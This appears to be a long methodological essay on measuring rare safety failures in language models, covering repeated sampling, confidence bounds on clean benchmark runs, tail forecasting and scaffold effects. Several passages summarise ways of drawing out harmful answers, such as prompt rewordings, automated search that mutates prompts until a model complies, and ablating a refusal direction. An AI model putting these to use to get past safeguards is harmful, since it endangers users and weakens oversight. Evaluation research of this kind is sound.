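*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows the difference between a failure rate and the number of prompts that can fail. The study used 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on risk categories in regulations and policies. Two small models answered each prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate run. Qwen 2.5 7B gave an unsafe answer 7.50% of the time in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B,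 the rate was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

Even the five-answer run shows that Qwen's failures were partly concentrated in certain prompts. About 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in five answers if every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, compared with 427 if all the failures had come from prompts that always fail.

Running 150 answers on every prompt is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts needed that many. In the short run, 4,923 Qwen prompts had no failures, but 790 of them failed at least once in the long run. The researchers trained a statistical model on the short-run results, using each prompt's wording and meaning, and ranked the 4,923 prompts with it. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the 790 hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random choice. For Gemma, the top tenth contained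 18.7% of the hidden failures. A much simpler rule, picking the prompts closest in meaning to those that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen, finding 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice.

The ranking selects prompts that are likely to fail, so it helps evaluators find failures but is a poor basis for estimating how common they are. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating the failure rate among the chosen prompts as the rate for the whole set. An evaluator who also wants to estimate the overall rate could spend part of the budget on a random subset.

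Judging errors also accumulate in this search, because a prompt counts as failing if the judge flags even one of its 150 answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, at random, would fail 14% of prompts whose answers were all safe. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Gemma's answers, because only 5% of Gemma's prompts had any flags. But when one researcher scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, the two agreed on only 80%, so some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes.

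An earlier study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026), reported a much larger effect of repetition. Broadwater tested four models on 90 AIR-Bench prompts at temperature zero, first with three answers per prompt and then with 100. With three answers, Gemma 3n E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100, they failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can substantially understate risk.

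Collecting more answers to the same prompts should not change the average score, because the expected failure rate is the same with three answers per prompt as with 100. It should lower the share of prompts with no failures, and that share did fall for all four models. Part of the gap in the averages comes from the scoring. The short test gave half marks to an answer that neither clearly refused nor gave harmful content, while the long test counted it as a full failure. With half marks in the long test, Gemma would score about 0.88, still far below 0.978. Chance variation over 270 answers would typically move the score by less than 0.02, so something other than the number of answers must have differed between the two tests, most likely the scoring.

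The detailed labels in Broadwater's data let readers compare the two models under different definitions of failure. Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful content counts as a failure, 11 times as often if failing to refuse counts too, and 2.5 times as often if incoherent answers also count. If the data had recorded only "pass" or "fail", readers could have calculated only one of these ratios.

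### Why temperature zero is no cure

Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeats can increase the variance between questions. Suppose the success rates on a true-or-false test are evenly spread, as in his earlier example, so that the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. The answer noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

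Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the variance when there is one answer per question, because the two kinds of variance at the normal temperature also add up to 1/4. With several answers per question, it leaves the evaluator worse off, since repeats average out only answer noise, which temperature zero has already removed. It can also change the score. If the rates at the normal temperature are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 67% at that temperature and 75% at zero.

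Running a refusal test at temperature zero can hide rare failures. A model that refuses a request 97% of the time at its usual temperature may refuse it every time at zero, so the evaluator would never see the answer that 3% of users get. Temperature zero can also produce more failures than a higher setting. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time at zero, largely because it produced incoherent text, and about 3% of the time at 0.8.

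Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a sum can depend slightly on the order in which the hardware adds the terms, and that order can change with how the software groups requests. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In Larsen's runs at temperature zero, Llama gave five identical answers on 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%. The judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, also gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five answers were identical.

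Differences in the text often leave the safety result unchanged. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, studied a technique that speeds up a large model by letting a small one propose tokens for it to check. In theory, the technique should not alter the output at temperature zero, but 267 of 2,859 pairs of answers differed. Only 10 of those differences changed the safety label. Switching to another number format changed 36% to 53% of the output bytes but moved no safety rate by more than three percentage points. Rounding noise therefore had little effect on average safety rates in the setups Kadadekar tested. It can still change the result for a particular prompt, so an evaluator who makes claims about individual prompts needs repeats even at temperature zero.

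### Plots, patients and prompts

In a classical experiment, the experimental unit is the smallest piece of material to which the experimenter can assign a treatment separately. In Fisher's manure trial, it is a plot of land. Weighing ten baskets of grain from one plot gives a better estimate of that plot's yield, but it doesn't measure how much plots differ. Analysing the ten baskets as if they were ten plots is called false replication, or pseudoreplication.

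In an AI evaluation, the right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is about one request, each new answer is a replicate. If it is about harmful requests in general, the prompts are the units, and repeated answers to the same prompt don't add replicates. If it is about a method of safety training, the units are models, and Larsen has only four of them despite his 70,080 answers. He noticed that Gemma was the most stable model and refused least, and he cautions that this pattern rests on four models. He was less careful in his main test of temperature. Judging by the statistics he reports, it treated 3,504 pairs of model and prompt as separate units, although they are the same 876 prompts given to four models. His conclusion probably still holds, because labels changed more often at temperature 1 than at zero in each of the four models.

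Units are even easier to miscount when a person is trying to break the model's safeguards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the model's last reply. The hundred prompts are one trial because each step depends on the ones before it. A replicate requires starting again with a different operator or seed and nothing carried over.

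In medicine, carry-over occurs when one drug is still working as the patient starts the next, so doctors leave a gap between drugs and vary their order. A language model needs no gap if the evaluator opens a new conversation and the scaffold has no memory or leftover files, because the model then starts from the same state as before. The same model can therefore receive every treatment, which is how Larsen could test every prompt at all four temperatures. Carry-over returns if the evaluator asks for the second answer in the same conversation, or if the software returns a stored copy of the first answer instead of generating a new one. The person doing the test can also introduce carry-over by learning from each attempt, even if the model retains nothing.

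Randomisation matters less here than in a field trial, but it is still needed. Fisher had to assign treatments at random because each plot could receive only one. When every prompt receives every treatment, the prompts can't differ between groups, but the times at which they are run can. An evaluator who runs all the attempts at one temperature on Monday and all those at another on Tuesday can't separate the effect of temperature from that of a change the provider made overnight. Running the conditions in random order, or alternating them, removes this confounding with almost no extra work. Resetting the model also doesn't make the prompts a random sample.

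### Going back for more data

An evaluator who collected one answer per prompt and later realises they needed two can often get the second the next day. Broadwater and Broadwater effectively did this on a large scale with their separate run of 150 answers. The two runs had nearly identical failure rates, which is some reassurance that neither model had changed much in between.

The same remedy works for single missing answers. In the short Gemma run, 40 of 28,470 answers were generation errors, which Broadwater and Broadwater counted as not unsafe. An evaluator can request such answers again, but should first find out why they are missing. If a provider's filter blocks the worst answers and reports an error, the missing answers are not a random sample, and repeating the request until an answer arrives makes the model look safer than it is.

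Evaluators can't re-run a test on the original model if its developer has withdrawn it or its provider has silently updated it under the same name. Broadwater and Broadwater did not keep the provider's exact model revisions, so anyone who repeats their test can't be sure of testing the same system. As a partial check, the evaluator can ask a random subset of the old prompts again and compare the failure rates, though this would miss a change that makes answers to some prompts safer and answers to others more dangerous. Outside testers who have access to a model only for a short period before release have to choose the number of answers per prompt before their access ends, because they can't add any afterwards.

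Open models avoid much of this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. Larsen also lists the software versions, hardware and batch size, which someone would need to reproduce his runs closely. Some checks don't require the model. To find out whether his first judge was biased, he gave all 70,080 stored answers to another judge.

### Four prompts out of 328

Evaluators sometimes have the necessary data but leave it out of the published report. Kaur describes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and found four on which its response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of the prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

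But the model had answered each prompt five times, so there were 1,640 answers. The card does not report how many of them were harmful, so the rate per answer can't be calculated. Kaur argues that this rate is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual answers. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. If Anthropic flagged prompts by some other rule, such as an average over the five answers, those limits may be wrong. The card adds that about half of the answers to one of the four prompts were affected, which suggests that failures cluster by prompt.

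By the general rule about moments, five answers per prompt identify five moments of the distribution of per-prompt rates. The summary reported only the share of prompts flagged under the one-harmful-answer rule. That single number combines all five moments, so readers can't recover the average from it. Outsiders also can't repeat the test without the held-out prompts. Reporting how many prompts had zero, one, two, three, four and five harmful answers would have been enough to recover all five moments.

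## No harmful answer in 520 prompts: what a clean test shows about rare failures

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests that developers often use to test refusals. Suppose a model answers each request once and a judge finds no harmful answers. The measured failure rate p is zero, and so is its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). Taken literally, a standard error of zero would mean that the model certainly never fails, so a clean test needs a different calculation.

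### The rule of three

Treat the 520 prompts as independent draws from a large pool, and let p be the probability of a harmful answer to a random prompt from that pool. A clean run then has probability (1 − p)^520. If p were 2%, a clean run would happen about three times in 100,000, so the result practically rules out a rate that high. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

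(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%, or one in 174

(A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for this error and extends to 0.71%.)

The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. It works even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

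In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues used the rule to warn fellow surgeons. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 across the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series.

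The bound is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the data, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. An evaluator who applied the 0.57% bound to a million similar requests would predict about 5,700 harmful answers, although a far safer model could easily have produced the same clean run. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that such caution can backfire when people use the bound in further calculations. It recommends Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a distribution describing what is known about the rate before the test) and updates it with the result.

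After a clean run, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. Two common priors meant to express ignorance give average estimates of one in 522 and one in 1,042. An informative prior can outweigh the test. If earlier versions of the model failed about once in 10,000 prompts, and the evaluator gives that experience the weight of 10,000 prompts, the clean run lowers the estimate only to one in 10,520. This is reasonable if the new model resembles the old ones, but the test provides little evidence that it does.

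### Unsafe models that pass

A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 gets through 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59.4% of the time, since 0.999^520 = 0.594. To reduce that chance to 5%, an evaluator needs n = log(0.05)/log(1 − p) prompts, rounded up:

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
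| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

AdvBench is therefore large enough to detect a failure rate of 1%, but about six times too small to detect 0.1% and almost 60 times too small to detect 0.01%.

The sample sizes come from Kaur, who works for a security company that may benefit if developers come to see public benchmarks as insufficient. The figures in the table are correct, though, and easy to check. Kaur credits the underlying bound to the 1983 article and claims no new mathematics. One caption in the paper wrongly describes two attack procedures as differing a hundredfold in evidence, while the table beneath it gives them 3.17 and 2.92 bits.

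Kaur also measures how much a clean run should change someone's mind. Suppose an official considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. A clean run on 520 prompts has a probability of 0.5% under the higher rate and 7.4% under the lower one, so the official's belief in the higher rate should drop from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities of a clean run are 59% and 77%, and the official's belief in the higher rate should drop only from 50% to 44%.

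Kaur concludes from the same calculation that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. When the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence, but both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should give about five harmful answers in 520, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should give between two and three, so a single harmful answer is closer to what the lower rate predicts. Kaur acknowledges this later in the paper. A single harmful answer is evidence for the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%, and the clean run is the stronger evidence only if the higher rate is above about 0.13%.

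### Why rescoring adds nothing

Kaur argues that analysing a clean run differently can't extract more information from it. Kaur bases this on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that a score that depends only on a record can't contain more information about the model than the record does. If the record is "0 harmful out of 520", every letter grade or safety index is computed from that zero, so two models with clean runs get the same grade even if one of them is ten times more dangerous.

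The argument requires a fixed scoring rule. If the evaluator has stored the answers, a stricter judge can rescore them and count partial compliance as a failure. This changes the event being counted and therefore its rate, and it uses information that the yes-or-no labels left out. Kaur considers more sensitive detection the only way to find a very rare harm with an ordinary benchmark.

However, a stricter judge doesn't directly help with the original question. If the 520 answers contain no partial compliance either, the evaluator can say that partial and full compliance together occur less than 0.57% of the time, but the bound for full compliance alone is still 0.57%. If some answers partly comply, the evaluator needs a further assumption about how often a model that partly complies would comply fully.

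Kaur also assumes that the prompts are approximately independent. If they come in clusters, an unsafe model is more likely to have a clean run by luck, and the true upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is higher. Finally, the testing budget must have a limit. Suppose developers are comparing two possible rates of harmful answers, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean run of 100,000 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by less than half. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

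### From test prompts to real use

So far, p has been the failure rate on the pool that the test prompts came from. AdvBench is not a random sample of the requests that a deployed model receives. A model could refuse every harmful request in English and comply with every one in Zulu. It would pass an English test of any size, but would still answer every harmful request from users who write in Zulu. Kaur makes the general point that all of a model's failures may be on prompts that are almost absent from the test but very common in use. Without an assumption that links the test prompts to those in use, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

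The failure rate in use is an average over all kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is:

Failure rate in use = sum over kinds of (share of requests × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose plainly worded harmful requests make up 1% of traffic, disguised ones make up 0.1%, and everything else is harmless. A test of 520 plainly worded requests with no harmful answers limits harmful answers to such requests to 0.0057% of all traffic. Harmful answers to disguised requests could add the full 0.1%, because the test doesn't rule out that the model complies with all of them. Even a million more plainly worded prompts would leave the total limit at about 0.1%.

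Kaur measured how much two benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared the 520 prompts from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench (another set of harmful requests) with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each text was converted into numbers in two ways, one based on its words and the other on its meaning. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Between benchmark prompts and real messages, it was 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

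This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but not that they differ from real attacks. People who try to misuse a model are a small part of its users, and their requests may closely resemble AdvBench. Kaur acknowledges this limit and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. By another of Kaur's measures, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from ordinary traffic, so a model that gives no harmful answers on one may still give some on the other.

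### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

A yes-or-no record also doesn't show how likely the model was to fail on each prompt. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and one that gets it once in a billion will usually both be recorded as refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recorded each prompt's rate of harmful answers and used those rates to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts.

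The researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, an AI model trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. In most of the experiments, the researchers wrote one sentence containing the harmful information and calculated the probability that the tested model would produce exactly that sentence. They did this by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which takes a single pass through the model and, unlike sampling answers, can measure a probability of one in a billion with so little computation. But this method misses every other phrasing of the same information.

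The forecast takes four steps:

1. Convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never lead to a probability above 1.
2. Rank the m test prompts and keep the ten highest scores. For each of them, work out the share of prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest and 10/m for the tenth.
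3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores.
4. For the worst of n future prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a. (The paper's printed equation has the wrong sign on b.) Then convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The highest probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶, and the other eight lie on the line between them. From the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks it by another third. The worst of 10,000 prompts should have an exponent of 2.67, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of 1.78, or 1.7%. If the evaluator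 had drawn one answer per prompt, the result would almost certainly have been 1,000 refusals, which would bound the average rate at 0.3% but give no information about the worst prompt.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls roughly in a straight line at high scores. They do not prove this assumption, but support it by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. Even if the assumption is right, the line may be straight only far beyond the test data. For example, a bell curve is of the Gumbel type, but the logarithm of its share bends steadily downwards, so a line fitted to ten points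 and extended a long way will overestimate the risk.

Jones and colleagues compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They tested both on larger sets of prompts for which they knew the true probabilities. They measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off.

| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
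|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | about 50 times too high or low | about 240 times |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | about 6 times | about 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | about 20 times | about 330 times |

An average error of 50 times is large, but the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability in 34% of cases, while the bell curve did so in 72%. In a safety test, overestimates are usually less harmful than underestimates, though they could lead a developer to delay a safe model.

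The last row of the table also covers small risks spread over many prompts, like those of the uniform model in the earlier example. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword from the correct instructions. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's rate of harmful answers in the larger set were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while using the highest rate seen in the test as the estimate was off by a factor of about 3. In cases where no test prompt produced harmful answers more than half the time but a prompt in the larger set did, the method forecast this 75% of the time. A developer would also need to know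 how often it forecasts such a prompt when there isn't one.

For the method to work, the test must be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight, and going from 100 to 1,000 prompts clearly improved the forecasts. Because the fit uses only ten points, a different random sample of prompts can change it considerably. When evaluators estimate the rates by sampling, they need enough answers for at least ten prompts to have failed. Above all, the future prompts must come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. They forecast for at most 500,000 prompts, and reused prompts beyond 100,000, so applying the method to a billion requests would be a much longer extrapolation.

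### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Estimating a small per-prompt rate from ordinary answers takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 answers from each of five open models to each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, another refusal benchmark. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from the judge's false alarms, which accumulate over so many answers.

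To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model and sampled from that instead. To do so, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a direction that distinguishes the two. Removing part of the activity along this direction makes the model refuse less often. They then corrected for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight:

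weight = probability of the answer in the original model / probability in the unsafe version

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. An evaluator would probably see no harmful answers in 500 from the original, but about 50 in 500 from the unsafe version, each with a weight of around 1/1,000. The estimate is then 50 × (1/1,000)/500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate.

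The weights correct the average, but they don't guarantee that any particular estimate is close. If the original model tends to fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, most samples contain no such failure and the estimate is too low. Occasionally a sample does contain one, with an enormous weight, and the estimate is far too high. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the unsafe version close to the original. They blended the two models' token probabilities, and had the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest. They chose the best settings by a search on a tenth of the requests.

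The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 answers are enough to estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. But at that rate, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one failure on average, and none 37% of the time, so they can't check the estimate precisely. The researchers also excluded from the comparison the requests for which the ordinary sample contained no failures, where the method matters most. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary answers.

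This version of importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that define the network), so outside testers who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

Because the estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could study many wordings. They asked Grok 3 for 25 rewordings of each request that were not designed as attacks. Grok 3 refused four requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. Small changes in wording often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's failure rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. To confirm the pattern, the researchers drew 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

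### A kind of prompt nobody sampled

Angell and colleagues used the rewordings to test whether they could predict the risk from new prompts. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 prompts in an evaluation set and treated the rest as future use. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions matched the remaining prompts well. However, the split randomly assigned individual rewordings rather than whole requests. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request ended up among the remaining prompts is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500, so the evaluation set almost certainly included some version of each of the 309 requests. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of known requests, which is useful but much easier than predicting the effect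 of new requests. Anyone who has the data and knows which request each rewording belongs to could run the harder test without collecting new answers, by keeping all rewordings of a request in the same set.

The formula also can't predict a failure rate higher than any in the evaluation set, because for such a τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero. The line that Jones and colleagues fit can predict higher rates, but only if the dangerous prompts follow the same pattern as the others.

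Suppose that, in the earlier example with 1,000 test prompts and a forecast of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model comply 90% of the time, and the rest follow the straight line. The test contains no such prompt with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. In that case, the ten highest scores are the same as they would be without the trick, so the forecast is still 1.7%, and a better fit to those ten points would not correct it. Yet 100,000 prompts contain ten examples of the trick on average, and almost certainly at least one.

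The results of Jones and colleagues provide limited reassurance about this problem. In the main experiment, a single model wrote all 100,000 prompts for each question from the same instructions, so the test and the simulated deployment contained the same mixture of approaches. Real users have many aims and ways of writing, and some share tricks with each other.

If a kind of prompt never appears among 1,000 random prompts from real traffic, the rule of three puts its share of that traffic below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A service with a million requests a day could still receive nearly 3,000 such prompts daily. Recording probabilities or using importance sampling doesn't lower the 0.3% limit, because both methods only extract more information from the prompts in the sample. The limit also applies only if future traffic resembles past traffic, and attackers have a strong reason to try new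 kinds of prompts.

Evaluators can also search for dangerous prompts, for instance with software that keeps changing a prompt until the model complies. A search can find kinds of prompts that random sampling would miss. But Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss common ones because it covered the wrong kinds of prompts. They also suggest continuing to measure per-prompt rates after release, on the prompts that users send. The data could then include new tricks once people start using them, though some of those people may already have succeeded by then.

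## Safety scores under different prompts and scaffolds

Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a bare model, which answers each question directly. But many people use the same model inside a scaffold, which may split up the question or make the model check its own answer. Angell and colleagues showed that rewording alone can greatly change a prompt's failure rate, so a score from one wording and no scaffold may not hold for other wordings or inside a scaffold. Evaluators can vary both the wording and the scaffold, but what they learn depends on which combinations they run.

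### Two models and two conditions

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests without a scaffold and 30% with one, while model B gives harmful answers to 20% without the scaffold and 22% with it.

| | Plain | Scaffolded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Average | 15% | 26% | |

Testing two models under different scaffolds confounds the effect of the model with the effect of the scaffold. An evaluator who tests model A without a scaffold and model B with one finds 10% and 22%, so A looks safer by 12 points. If the evaluator instead scaffolds only A, the results are 30% for A and 20% for B, so B looks safer by 10 points.

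Reanalysis can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. The results, 10% for A without the scaffold and 22% for B with it, would also appear if the scaffold had no effect and B were worse, or if the models were identical and the scaffold added 12 points. More attempts on the same two combinations wouldn't help. Testing a third combination isn't enough either, unless the evaluator assumes that the scaffold adds the same amount to both models. That assumption predicts 40% for B with the scaffold, but the true rate is 22%.

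The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factors. The scaffold adds 20 points for A and 2 for B, so its main effect is 11 points. Switching from A to B adds 10 points in the plain condition and removes 8 in the scaffolded one, so the main effect of the model is 1 point. The interaction is the difference between the scaffold's two effects, 20 − 2 = 18 points. (Some textbooks halve this.)

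A main effect of 1 point makes the models look equally safe, but A is clearly safer without scaffolding and B is clearly safer with it. The average also gives equal weight to plain and scaffolded use. If only a tenth of use is scaffolded, A's overall rate is 12% and B's is 20.2%.

Some interactions appear on one scale but not on another. If a scaffold raises one model's failure rate from 5% to 10% and another's from 20% to 40%, the increases differ in percentage points, but both rates double. In the table, the models' ranking reverses, and no change of scale can remove that reversal.

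### Six models in four configurations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, testing six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. The three multiple-choice benchmarks are BBQ, which tests for social bias; TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; and a set of opinion questions that tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

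Each model answered each question once in each of four configurations:

- Direct: one call to the model.
- ReAct: the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines their answers.

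This produced 62,808 attempts, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. He had preregistered his hypotheses, his main analysis, and a margin of two percentage points within which he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use. He lists his departures from this plan, which include adding a sixth model and changing the main statistical method. He also added new sycophancy questions after discovering that the original ones tested factual knowledge about AI, and kept the old set as a control.

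Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each scored 0.8 points lower than direct answers, within the margin. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

These averages obscure how much a scaffold's effect varied by benchmark and model. The multi-agent scaffold looks equivalent to direct use overall, but it lowered BBQ scores by about 8 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The scaffold's effect therefore differed by 35.6 points between those two models.

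Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Much of the benchmark's share reflects how hard each test is and how it defines a safe answer, since direct scores range from 34% on the sycophancy questions to 91% on BBQ. The scaffold's share is small partly because opposite effects cancel out. DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

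The table has no sycophancy score for Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered all 2,000 attempts meant for it, and Gringras excluded them. Gemini's average of 89.6% for direct use therefore covers three benchmarks, while Opus's 85.2% covers four, including sycophancy, which has the lowest scores. Without sycophancy, Opus would average about 94% and score higher than Gemini. Analysts can make this correction from the published figures, but they would need new runs to measure Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy.

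Storing the answers also let Gringras correct how he scored refusals. In an earlier version of the paper, he had detected them by searching for keywords, although he had registered a language model as the judge. He later had the judge score the same answers and found that the keyword method had created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

### Where the answer options went

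Map-reduce changes the question as well as the number of calls. The splitting step tends to drop the answer options, so the workers answer an open question and the final call must choose an option based on their answers. In the 150 map-reduce runs Gringras traced, option labels appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

To see how much this mattered, he added the options to every worker's prompt and repeated map-reduce on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, with these numbers of safe answers:

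| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103, or about 60%. This is the best available estimate of how much of the loss came from the missing options, but it is rough. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may have helped on its own, and the estimate covers only two of the four benchmarks.

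In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 percentage points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, it lowered the share of correct answers by 9.2 points. Removing the options also changed the ranking on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 scored highest with options and Opus 4.6 scored highest without them.

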